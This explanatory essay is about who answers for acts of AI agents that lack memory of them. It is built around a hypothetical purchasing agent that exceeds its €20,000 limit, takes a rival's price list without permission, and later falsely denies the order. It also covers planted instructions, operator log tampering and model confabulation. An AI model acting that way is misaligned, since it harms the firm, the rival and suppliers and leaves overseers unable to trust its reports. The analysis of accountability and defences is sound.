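# Responsibility for what an AI agent did and no longer remembers

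## How can an agent's action outlast its memory of it?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, with little human direction at each step. Its actions have lasting effects outside the software, such as goods shipped, money moved or a file sent from a server, and many of the records of those effects last too. But many agents start each new piece of work with no memory of the last one, so a cryptographic record can tie an act to an agent that doesn't remember it when someone asks.

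Who should answer for such an act is unsettled. It could be the later agent, the person or firm it acted for (its principal), the company that trained the model (the developer), or some combination. Philosophers have long argued over whether people deserve blame for what they cannot remember, courts have dealt with defendants who have amnesia, and the law has old rules on when one party answers for what another did. But the people who developed these ideas were not thinking of an actor whose owner can turn off its memory through a setting.

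### The order for 500 pumps

Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent to spend at most €20,000. On Monday, one running copy of the agent orders 500 pumps for €60,000, with a digital signature that the supplier can verify. When the task ends, the system discards all the information that copy was using. On Thursday, the supplier asks about the order. A new copy of the agent finds nothing about it and replies, falsely, that the firm placed no order.

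In a variant, Monday's copy also took a rival's price list from a server it had no permission to use. This harmed a rival that never chose to deal with the firm, and it would have been wrong even if the firm had asked for it.

Current products are not far from this. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists processing and routing procurement requests as an example of what the company's agents can do, and signing an order is a short step beyond routing a request. By default, these agents ask a person before they change or send anything through a connected app, but for some apps the agent's builder can set this to "Never ask". Administrators can also restrict the values an agent may pass to an app, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). In that product, then, a €60,000 order could go out unseen only if somebody had loosened the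 default. A limit written only in the agent's instructions is also weaker than one the ordering software enforces. *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes written instructions as "context, not enforced configuration".

### What an agent consists of

The **model** is the trained network. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in every running copy, and running a copy does not change them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a model on its own as a "stateless inference engine", which takes in text, returns text and carries nothing over to the next request. An agent puts the model inside a loop of observing, reasoning and acting that accumulates information.

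Foster defines an agent by four components: a goal, a generator that works out what to do next, a memory, and an interface to the world. A language model alone doesn't meet this definition, partly because it has no memory of its own. The software around the model has to supply whatever the purchasing agent remembers from one week to the next. Foster deliberately leaves out authority because it is a relation between the agent and its principal. Monday's order shows why one would separate authority from ability, since the agent was able to spend €60,000 but had authority to spend only €20,000.

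An **instance** is one running copy of the model working on one task or conversation. For example, each working thread in Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, has its own session, which runs in a temporary space on a cloud server. Monday's copy and Thursday's copy of the purchasing agent are two instances. If the firm has not changed the model in between, their weights are identical.

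An instance's knowledge of its task is held in its **context**: the instructions, the files it has read, the messages so far and its own earlier output. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Anthropic puts this at a million tokens for many of its current models (a token is a word or part of one). Foster likens the window to human working memory.

A **memory store** is a set of files or a database that carries information from one instance to later ones. A **log** is a record of actions that the surrounding system keeps, whether or not any instance can read it. OpenAI keeps an agent's memory separately for each user or Slack channel. It also gives organisations unalterable logs of the agent's runs, its calls to other apps, and every time it reads, writes or deletes a memory. The purchasing agent could therefore have no memory of Monday while the firm's auditors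 have a full record of the day.

### What remains when a session ends

A session is the work an instance does in one continuous context. The steps below, based on Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, show what happens to each part in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents.

1. The deployer, meaning whoever puts the agent to work (here the firm), opens a session. The instance begins with a fresh context. If the deployer has attached a memory store, the instance sees it as a folder, and a note in its instructions gives the location. The deployer cannot attach a store once the session is running.
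2. The instance works. The service records what it does as a stream of events, and anything the instance writes to the folder goes into the store.
3. The session ends, and "any state the agent built up is gone".
4. The transcript remains until someone deletes it, and so does the store. The weights are as they were. The supplier still has its signed order.
5. A later session begins with a fresh context again. It can read the store if the deployer attaches it. Monday's transcript is not part of what it starts with.

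A complication arises between the second step and the third because, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session that finishes its work goes idle rather than terminating. If the supplier's message had reached Monday's idle session, the instance there could have answered with the order still in its context. Amazon Web Services offers developers something similar, saving each question and response as an event so that an agent can reload the whole conversation if the customer comes back later. Whether Thursday's instance knows about the order therefore depends partly on where the firm's software sends incoming mail.

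A session's transcript is also separate from the agent's memory stores. Archiving a session keeps its history, while deleting it permanently removes the record, the events and the files it produced but leaves the memory stores untouched. A firm can therefore have the agent's notes without a transcript to check them against, or a full transcript that no instance ever reads.

### How products carry memory over

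Agents differ in whether they keep memories by default. Managed Agents carry nothing over between sessions unless the deployer attaches a memory store. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, its coding agent Codex also starts without memory, but once the user turns the setting on, the software condenses earlier threads into local files. In Claude Code, memory is on by default, and the agent writes its own notes as it works.

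ChatGPT draws on past chats and saved details when the user has memory enabled, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says it does not keep every detail of every conversation. Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel and shares those from public channels across the workplace. If someone asks it to look back, it can also open transcripts of earlier sessions, but it cannot search their full text. A supplier might therefore get a better answer by writing "check what you did on Monday" than by writing "where are my pumps?"

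For developers who build their own agents, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* separates the record of a session from the agent's memory of it. One service stores the session's messages and actions in order. Another uses a language model to extract "only the most meaningful information" and save it as short facts for later sessions.

An agent may also have no memory of an action because its memory system isn't meant to record it. Most of the examples in the documentation are preferences, project conventions, lessons and facts about the user. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* advises keeping stable facts in memory rather than a running log of events. An order for 500 pumps is an event, so a memory that works as intended may hold the firm's preferred date format but nothing about the order or the €60,000.

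### Four ways for the memory to be missing

Often nobody recorded the action. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a form of memory in which the model requests changes to files and the deployer's software makes them. Its instructions tell the instance to assume it will be interrupted, because it may lose any progress it has not recorded. Monday's instance would have to decide mid-task that the order was worth noting. In Claude Code, the agent saves only what it judges useful for later, and some sessions leave no notes. A store also rejects new notes if it is read-only or has reached its limit of 10,000. Codex skips short sessions, and one of its settings excludes any thread that used web search or outside tools, which a purchasing thread almost certainly would.

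An agent can lose the details of an action during the same session if its conversation is summarised. When a conversation in Anthropic's Claude Code nears the limit of the context window, the software replaces it with a structured summary. It then reloads up to five recently changed files, but only the names of those over 5,000 tokens. Monday's instance could therefore lose both the details of the order and the spending limit before Monday was over. Anthropic tells users that an instruction that disappears after this step may have existed only in the conversation, and advises them to put it in a permanent file. If the firm typed "at most €20,000" into the chat and the summary omitted it, the omission would be a cause of the overspending and would also make it harder to explain.

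Routine housekeeping can delete an agent's memories. With the memory tool, one command on a folder removes everything inside it, and Anthropic recommends that deployers periodically clear out files that no instance has opened for a long time. Google lets developers set an expiry date on memories, and Microsoft has default expiry times in a preview of its own agent memory. The memory of the order could be lost this way without anyone having thought about it. People can also delete memories on purpose, sometimes less innocently. Anyone in a channel can tell Claude Tag to forget an entry. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, an owner can delete a channel's sessions, transcripts and memory together, after which the agent stays in the channel and "starts fresh". On its Enterprise plan, Anthropic also lets owners set a period of 30 days or more after which the system can delete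 inactive sessions and their transcripts.

A firm that deliberately deleted its agent's notes about the pumps might leave good evidence of having done so. In Managed Agents, past versions of a note stay available for 30 days after the agent wrote them, even if someone has deleted the note. A deployer can remove the content of an old version, but the record of who changed what, and when, remains.

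The remaining case is a change of model. OpenAI lets builders choose the model behind a workspace agent, and Managed Agents fix the model for the length of a session but allow a different one in the next. The change need not erase anything, because the memory store is separate from the model. Memory is lost if the deployer starts the new version with an empty store, or if some of what the old version had learned was in its weights. Foster counts behaviours that come from fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) as a kind of procedural memory, like a person's knowledge of how to ride a bicycle, and a replacement model would not inherit them. A change of model also makes it harder to call Monday's and Thursday's instances "the same agent", because they no longer share even their weights, only things like a name, an account and a set of instructions.

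An agent can also save a note that later sessions don't read. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes at the start of a session, and the notes stay on one machine. If a private Slack channel becomes public, new Claude Tag sessions there stop reading what the agent saved while it was private. OpenAI's workspace agents are designed not to share memory between ChatGPT and Slack, so an agent that received the purchasing instruction in one and the supplier's question in the other would not remember the instruction when it answered.

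When assigning responsibility, the reason an agent can't remember an action may matter more than the fact that it can't. A developer's default setting, an automatic summary, a manager's decision to delete records and a careless upgrade can all leave a later instance equally unaware of the action, but different people could have prevented each of them.

### Three meanings of "who is responsible?"

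Foster asks who is responsible when one agent hands a task to another and the second misbehaves, and treats this as an open design problem. The word "responsible" covers at least three questions there, and all of them arise in the case of the pumps.

*Attribution* means establishing which agent, account or person the order came from. *Answerability* means being the one who can rightly be asked to explain and justify an act. *Liability* is a legal matter of who must pay, put things right or take a punishment. These can fall to different parties. The order might trace back to Monday's instance, but the head of purchasing might have to explain it and the firm might have to pay for it.

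The signature and the log remain whatever Thursday's instance recalls, but they don't settle whose act it was. The act could belong to a single instance, to the model, or to the standing agent with its name and account, and people who propose identifiers for AI agents disagree about which of these to track. Foster points out that copying makes an old philosophical puzzle practical: if there are two copies of an agent, which is the original? Losing memory bears on whose act the order was if shared memory is part of what makes two instances one agent, but not if a shared account is enough.

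Answerability requires giving reasons for an action, and a log may not record them. It can show a call to the ordering system with a quantity of 500 and a price of €120, but it may not show whether the instance misread the limit, lost it in a summary, or followed an instruction that somebody had planted in an email. Monday's context held the best evidence of the cause, and Foster lists keeping agents accountable after the relevant context has gone as a research challenge. The blog essay *Memory Should Make Agents Accountable* goes further, criticizing an agent without memory for having "No history of decisions that the system can be held to". However, the supplier would still expect an explanation from the firm's managers, even if they never knew about the order either.

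Liability divides again, into compensation and punishment. The supplier's loss is the same whether or not anyone remembers the order, so memory seems to have little bearing on who should cover it. Punishment is less clear, and the stolen price list is a better example of this than the pumps. Punishment is supposed to express blame or discourage people from reoffending, and it is not obvious that it does either when applied to an instance with no link to the offence. The firm also controls the agent's notes, and would have a reason to delete them if forgetting reduced what anyone owed.

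## What does a signed record prove about who acted?

In the pumps case, the supplier's only evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory is a digitally signed order. That may not be enough to attribute the order to someone, because a digital signature establishes less than its name suggests.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers with a mathematical link between them. The firm keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but with a sound algorithm and a long enough key, nobody has a practical way to work back from it to the private one. Monday's order goes through these steps:

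1. Before the agent starts work, the firm's software generates the key pair. An organisation that the supplier trusts issues a certificate linking the public key to the firm's name.
2. The instance writes the order for 500 pumps at €60,000. The software around the model runs the text through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). Changing one character gives a completely different hash.
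3. The software combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, and sends it along with the order.
4. The supplier hashes the order it received and checks the result against the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the text is unchanged.

If somebody had changed 500 to 5,000 on the way, the check would fail. The check needs only the text, the signature and the public key, so the supplier could repeat it in five years, after the firm had deleted the agent, its notes and the private key.

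### What "non-repudiation" means

The supplier wants what security engineers call *non-repudiation*, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having sent or approved something. ITU's *Information technology* (1996), better known as X.813, is a recommendation from the UN's telecommunications agency that sets out a general framework for non-repudiation and is still in force. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1997) contains the identical text, which gives the goal as "irrefutable evidence concerning a claimed event or action" that can settle a dispute about whether it happened. Proof of origin counters a sender who falsely denies sending a message, and proof of delivery counters a recipient who falsely denies receiving it. ITU lists six mechanisms from the framework, including digital signatures, time stamping and notaries.

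The newer standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), describes almost the same goal without the word "irrefutable". It also excludes the arbitration of disputes from its scope, so a firm could follow the standard fully and still have to go to court over whether it owes €60,000.

Proof of sending is also different from proof of approval. *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) quotes a draft ISO guideline that treats them as separate services and defines proof of origin as the two combined. Monday's signature is good evidence that the firm's system sent the order, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the firm approved it.

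The *non-repudiation* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists eleven definitions that vary in scope. The one from the federal standard for digital signatures refers to data from "a specific entity in possession of the private key". Others refer to an individual who falsely denies having performed an action, and one refers to "the inability to deny responsibility for performing a specific act". A calculation on a hash can show that someone had the key. Identifying the person who acted also requires evidence about who controlled the key, and determining responsibility requires law or ethics.

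### From the key to the party

McCullagh and Caelli, a lawyer and an information-security professor, argued that the engineers' meaning of "non-repudiation" conflicts with the legal one. In law, people can always repudiate a signature attributed to them by claiming that it is forged, or that it is genuine but the other side obtained it by fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. If they claim forgery, the party relying on the signature has to prove otherwise. Under the engineers' meaning, the key's owner either bears that burden or loses the right to deny the signature at all.

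McCullagh and Caelli objected that verification takes place after the signing and shows only that somebody used the private key. A witness can watch a person sign on paper, but the organisation that issues a certificate does not see the key being used. Malicious software could copy a key without its owner noticing, and the owner would then struggle to prove the theft, just as the recipient would struggle to rule it out. They proposed a secure signing device, without which they thought the burden of proof could not workably fall on either the owner or the recipient. Twelve years later, *the myth of non repudiation* (2012), a commentary on the Canadian legal site Slaw, disputed the belief, still held by some engineers and e-signature vendors, that the technology left a signer unable to deny anything.

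AI agents widen the gap, because even the rightful owner of the key may not have had the signed order in mind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *key-holder* non-repudiation, which engineers can reliably achieve, from *intent* non-repudiation, which would prove that a human understood and intended the specific result. Suppose a manager at the firm typed "restock the warehouse" and a model turned that into an order for 500 pumps at €120 each. The probabilistic reasoning that produced the order leaves no cryptographic record. Surapani and colleagues think more cryptography can't solve this, so either a person has to approve consequential actions or somebody has to show formally that the action fell within the instruction.

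People who must approve every action may start approving them without checking. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) raises this worry and notes that permission for a batch of actions with a defined scope can still be checked afterwards. If an agent places dozens of small orders a day, a signed limit on the batch is probably better evidence of what the firm wanted than dozens of separate approvals.

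### Who has to prove what

In the United States, the main rule is section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. It attributes an electronic signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party can show this in any manner, including with evidence of how effective a security procedure is. A signature that verifies is therefore strong evidence for the supplier, but section 9 creates no presumption, so the supplier still has to persuade the court. The signature's legal effect is a separate question that depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties.

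The drafters' official comment gives an example close to the purchasing agent. A person's computer is programmed to order goods when stock information falls within certain parameters, and it issues a purchase order. The drafters treat the order as that person's act. Monday's instance went outside its parameters, though, and whether the firm must honour such an order depends on the law of agency and contract.

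The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 reserves electronic signatures for human beings and gives companies electronic seals instead. An AI agent is neither a human being nor a company, so the pump order would carry the firm's seal or a manager's signature. An advanced signature, the regulation's middle grade, must be made with signing data that the signer can keep under their "sole control". That requirement would be hard to meet if a manager left a personal key with an agent that runs all night. The equivalent seal requires only that the company have "control" of the signing data.

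Courts cannot reject a signature or seal merely because it is electronic, but *qualified* signatures and seals, the top grade, have stronger legal effects. They require a certificate from a supervised provider and a certified signing device. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and their stated origin is correct. If the pump order had a qualified seal, the firm would have to produce evidence that the order came from somewhere else. The presumption does not extend to whether the agent had authority to spend the money.

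Under Article 13 of the UN's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a recipient who properly applied a checking procedure agreed with the sender could treat a message as the sender's, with some exceptions, such as when the sender had warned them. McCullagh and Caelli criticised this rule for reversing the burden of proof. In 1999 Australia instead bound the supposed sender only if the message came from them or was sent with their authority. The difference is considerable for a firm whose agent forgets, because under Article 13 the firm would have to prove that an order was not its own even when no running instance of the agent remembers it.

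### A log with three entries

The signed order is a single document, so anyone who wants to reconstruct all of Monday needs the firm's log. The firm has an interest in what that log contains. A common protection is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

Suppose the log has three entries: the spending limit, the order and the supplier's confirmation. Real systems use SHA-256, but here we use a toy hash so the arithmetic is easy to follow. To get each entry's hash, we multiply the previous entry's hash by 31, add the number in the new entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first entry has no previous hash, so we use 0.

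| Entry | Original number | Original hash | After an edit to entry 2 | After the operator rebuilds the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spending limit (€) | 20,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2. Order total (€) | 60,000 | 46 | 923 | 923 |
| 3. Pumps confirmed | 500 | 929 | 929, computed from 46 | 200 |

If someone changes the order total to €20,000 to hide the overspending, the hash of entry 2 becomes 923. Entry 3 still contains the old value, 46, so anyone who checks the chain finds a break. But an operator who holds the whole log can replace 46 with 923 in entry 3 and recompute its hash as 200, which makes the chain consistent again. Signing each entry doesn't prevent this if the operator also holds the signing key.

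The operator is caught only if an outsider already has the number 929. The firm could have deposited it on Monday evening with an auditor, the supplier or a public ledger. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, chains its log in this way and supplies the latest hash so that operators can deposit it elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log the operator controls may reveal tampering but still requires others to trust the operator.

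Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection helps to detect tampering. They altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain detected nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the final event, because no later event recorded its hash. Committing to a combined hash for each batch of events caught that edit too. Neither method detected forks, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Posting the batch hashes on a public blockchain exposed all ten forks tested.

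The *aiAuthZ* design lets an operator make the contents of old entries in a chain unrecoverable while keeping their hashes, partly so that people can have their personal data erased. The firm might then be able to prove that its agent made a decision on Monday and that the system allowed it, but not to show the full text of the order.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature and an accurate log still leave at least five things about the order uncertain. Four common safeguards address some of them.

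| What may have gone wrong | Independent timestamp | Key revocation | A key for each instance | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the key | Shows whether the signature existed before revocation | Stops people trusting later signatures | Limits the damage to one session | Can show that the key sits in protected hardware |
| Many instances share the key | Narrows the candidates | No help | Identifies the instance | Little help alone |
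| Someone planted instructions | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| The wrong model version was running | Helps only with deployment records | No help | Helps if the certificate names the version | Helps if it measures the model |
| The agent lacked authority | No help | Helps only if the firm had already withdrawn it | No help | No help |

Someone who steals an agent's signing key can sign orders that verify as well as Monday's did. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, includes the theft of an agent's persistent identity, which gives the thief long-term access without going through the agent's conversational interface or its guardrails. The firm can revoke the key by publishing a notice that nobody should trust it any longer, but a thief who signs on Wednesday can write Monday's date on the order. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera,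 2026) deals with this by relying on the time a public log received the record rather than the date the signer wrote. Orders signed between the theft and the revocation remain doubtful.

A signing key is harder to steal if the agent can't access it. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that deal with each other, a protected layer of software called the kernel holds the key and signs on the agent's behalf. To deny a signature, the agent's owner would have to claim that someone had compromised the kernel, and others could examine that claim. This protects well against copied keys, but it doesn't help when the agent itself asks the kernel to sign the wrong order.

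*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) reports 80 attempts to break a similar arrangement, including replaying a single-use handshake, overwriting the user's identity and signing more often than a quota allowed. All of them failed, and the checks took between 0.02 and 4.10 milliseconds on average. None of the checks involved judging whether a request was sensible, but a firm could enforce a €20,000 limit at the same point as the quota, before a signature is created.

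If every instance of the purchasing agent signs with the same key, the signature on the pump order identifies the firm's purchasing account but not the instance that placed the order on Monday. A separate key for each session would identify the instance. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a demanding standard for "agent nonrepudiation". For every action of a designated kind, the record must link the agent's identity, the content of the action and its position in the session, so that nobody, including the agent and its operator, can later change or deny any of these undetected. This precision matters little for deciding which firm to invoice, but it matters more for an investigator who needs to find the right transcript among thousands.

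Some systems authenticate messages with a secret key that the sender and recipient share, which makes the record even weaker evidence of who acted. The supplier would know that a message came from the firm, but couldn't prove it to a judge, because the supplier could have produced the same authentication code itself. The ISO/IEC standard allows for evidence from shared secrets only if a separate authority generates that evidence.

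**Planted instructions** are text in a web page or email written to steer an agent that reads it, such as a hidden line telling purchasing agents to order 500 units. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. The key is safe, the software is the right version and the signature is valid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released between April 2024 and July 2025, although the rate was falling. A record of what the instance had read would help more here than a better signature. For example, it could show that the hidden line was on the supplier's own website, which could weaken the supplier's demand for payment.

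A signed record does not prove which model version acted, because the signing key belongs to an account and the firm can change the model behind the account without changing the key. Hardware attestation, in which a chip measures the software a machine has loaded and signs the result, would show which model ran, but not whether that model was fit to handle purchasing. In late 2025, however, OWASP wrote that cryptographic attestation mechanisms for language models did not yet exist. A firm that reaches its model through the developer's online service would also need the developer to provide the attestation, because the firm has no access to the machine.

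The ordering software let Monday's instance spend €60,000, although the firm had permitted only €20,000. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Attaching a signed statement of the agent's limits to each order would partly solve this. In some formats, anyone who passes the authority on can narrow it but not widen it. If the order for the pumps had carried such a statement, the supplier could have seen the limit before shipping.

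Most organisations don't seem to have achieved this yet. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

### Signed records built for agents

OWASP lists "Repudiation & Untraceability" as one of 17 threats to AI agents. The threat covers actions that nobody can trace because of poor logging or opaque decisions, so it is broader than false denial. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker exploits weak logging in a financial system so that unauthorised transactions leave incomplete records or none. In another, a regulated company's logging fails so often, without any attacker, that the company can't show whether its AI followed the rules. The purchasing firm resembles the second case more than the first. OWASP recommends signed, unalterable logs with real-time monitoring. A separate OWASP scoring system lists "Agent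 Untraceability" among its ten core risks.

Several groups published designs for such records in 2026. The flight recorder from Bindschaedler and colleagues saves eight things about each action, including what the model proposed, the rules the system checked, any human approval, what ran, what changed and the sources the agent had consulted. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The team estimated that depositing hashes once every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. At one event per second, this schedule leaves up to 100 seconds of activity at a time with no outside check. Depositing every ten events would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

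So the expense is trivial next to an order for €60,000. The evidence that the recorder is useful is weaker, because most tests used synthetic data and only 38 events came from real agents. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured record returned just the relevant one. This comparison somewhat overstates the recorder's advantage, because the ordinary log was very basic.

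Figuera's design, Sello, instead has the service that the agent calls sign a receipt of what it observed, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to make and 0.28 to check, and occupies 467 bytes. In the pumps case, the supplier's system would issue the receipt, and the firm could discover the order on Monday night without asking its agent.

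Figuera acknowledges the scheme's limits. No service had adopted it when he described it, and services have little reason to. A service could collude with the agent's operator to issue false receipts. In a dispute with the supplier, the supplier's receipt is also hardly neutral, so the firm's own signature on the order remains the better evidence against the firm. An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts. The owner finds receipts by searching for the token the agent presented, so if Monday's instance got into the rival's server without presenting that token, the search would turn up nothing about the price list.

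Missing entries are a problem for every design. A hash chain protects the entries that exist, but it still verifies if the software never recorded an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. Checking the hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed them all.

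It is therefore easier to prove that an agent broke its limits than that it never did, an asymmetry that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out formally. One authenticated action, together with a complete list of what the agent was permitted to do, can be enough to prove a violation. To support the claim that there was none, the firm needs independent records that would have shown any violation. The signed order is therefore strong evidence of the overspending. But if the rival accuses the firm of taking its price list, the firm can't clear itself by producing its own log with no such entry, even if the log passes verification.

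### Attribution without memory

Attributing an order to the key that signed it doesn't require the agent to remember placing it. Thursday's instance told the supplier that the firm had placed no order, but the signature on the order is still valid. Non-repudiation is meant to defeat false denials, and it works equally well against lies and honest mistakes.

An agent that forgets can still be held fairly easily to a genuine signature, but its lack of memory matters more when the firm claims that a thief used its key. A human buyer who says "I never signed that" is giving evidence, and a court can ask where they were and judge whether to believe them. Thursday's instance has no information about Monday, so it would give the same answer whether the order was genuine or forged, and its denial should count for nothing. Without a witness who might have helped to expose a forgery, the firm must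 rely on access records, timestamps and whatever its log contains, which makes a false signature rather hard to contest.

The signature also doesn't show why the instance placed the order. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder because its form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The recorder does keep a list of the sources the instance consulted, with a hash of each. An investigator might learn from it that Monday's instance opened an email asking for 500 pumps shortly before ordering them. The investigator could reasonably guess that the email caused the order, but nothing in the record would confirm it.

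## Can a later instance give a reliable account of the act?

Monday's log records what the purchasing agent did but not why, so the firm may ask the agent on Thursday, and Thursday's instance will usually give an answer. It may be reporting what it read in a record of Monday, recognising Monday's text as the kind of thing its model writes, or making up a plausible story. It can phrase any of these in the same confident first person ("I ordered 500 pumps because stock was low"), so the firm can't tell from the wording which it is getting.

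When a later instance describes the act from a record, its account is about as reliable as that record. The instance is in the position of a new employee reading a predecessor's file. It can misread the record or leave things out, so an investigator should ask which record it used and then read that record directly.

### Why an instance makes things up

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next token to the text in its context. Suppose the supplier asks Thursday's instance, "Why did you order 500 pumps?" The context contains this question and some instructions for a purchasing agent, but nothing about Monday. The question implies that the agent placed an order and had a reason. Low stock or a bulk discount would be a plausible answer, and the model could give either without remembering the order. If the supplier had instead asked, "Did your firm place an order this week?",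 a likely answer would have been no. The same gap in memory can therefore lead to an invented explanation or a false denial, depending on how the question is phrased.

A well-designed agent would say that it has no record of the act. But models learn from text in which people constantly describe their own thoughts and motives. Lindsey (2026), in the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says this gives them "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", whether or not they are introspective.

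One of Lindsey's results shows how much a model's answer can depend on the question. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might plant a concept in its network and asked whether it noticed one. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", again with nothing planted, it said yes about 20% of the time. That question is vague enough that a yes isn't clearly false, but an investigator would still do better to ask "What records do you have of Monday?" than "Why did you do it?"

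### Can a model recognise its own writing?

If Thursday's instance could recognise the order or the email that went with it as its own work, that might partly make up for the missing memory. Early results were encouraging. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had models write summaries and then try to pick out their own. Several could do this to some extent without extra training.

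Later tests were less favourable. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used texts from ten models and asked each model whether it had written a given text. Most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no, since only one text in ten was its own. When the models had to name the author from the ten, their answers were close to random, and only four or five of them ever named themselves.

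The difference probably has a lot to do with how hard the task is. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses an easier comparison. A model continues a 128-character opening and then has to distinguish its own continuation from the one a human wrote. The benchmark's description calls this "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model relies on patterns in the text and doesn't recall writing it.

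There is also some evidence that models react differently to their own text even when they can't identify its author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about what comes next. Models had lower entropy after reading their own text than after reading other models' text, even when every model was told to write as a pirate or a scientist. The effect was strongest when the model both wrote and read the text in its default assistant role.

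In the pump case, though, even perfect self-recognition would identify only the model that wrote the order, not the particular agent. Monday's instance shares its weights with every other instance of the model, including those working for other companies, so Thursday's instance might find an order placed for one of them just as familiar. If the firm had switched models on Wednesday, Monday's order would look less familiar even though the agent had kept its name and account. An order also consists mostly of product codes and prices, which leave little room for a recognisable style.

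A model's claim of authorship can also be manipulated. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity linked to self-recognition in a small Llama model. By adjusting this pattern, they could make the model claim or disclaim texts regardless of who had written them. The supplier couldn't do this to the firm's agent, but someone who controls the agent's weights could.

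### Planted words and planted thoughts

Lindsey mainly asked whether models can report on their own internal states. A report counted as introspection only if it was accurate and depended on the state it described through the network's internal activity. A model that infers what it was "thinking" from its earlier output doesn't qualify. By this standard, an instance that reads Monday's transcript and explains the order is interpreting a document, much as an outsider would.

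To test this, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word. Subtracting the average activity for other words left a pattern that roughly represented the word's concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the network while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials.

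The failures are at least as relevant here. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied that it had detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." So a model can deny an influence that is visible in the same reply. When Lindsey injected random patterns instead of real concepts, the model noticed something in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named had no discernible connection to the patterns. Lindsey suspects it made the words up. An instance could similarly recognize that something went wrong on Monday but get all the details wrong.

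Another experiment tested whether a model would accept a reply it had not produced as its own. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply in a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it in the next turn, the model said the word had been an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread into the network's activity at a point before the inserted reply, and the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently comparing the reply with its own earlier internal state, so altering that state led it to claim a word it had not chosen.

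This ability depends on having the earlier conversation in context, and Thursday's instance doesn't have it. But the firm could reload Monday's complete transcript into the same model. The model's internal activity depends on its weights and the text before it, so reloading would recreate nearly the same states Monday's instance had when it placed the order. A reloaded session's account is therefore more reliable than that of a fresh instance with a summary, but it is still unreliable, since Lindsey found that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Lindsey tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and the most capable ones did best, so current models may be more reliable.

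Someone could also edit the transcript before reloading it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, studies whether models can tell when someone has changed their earlier messages. Until a model can do that reliably, a reloaded instance accepting a transcript as its own is no evidence that the transcript is genuine.

### Training models to confess

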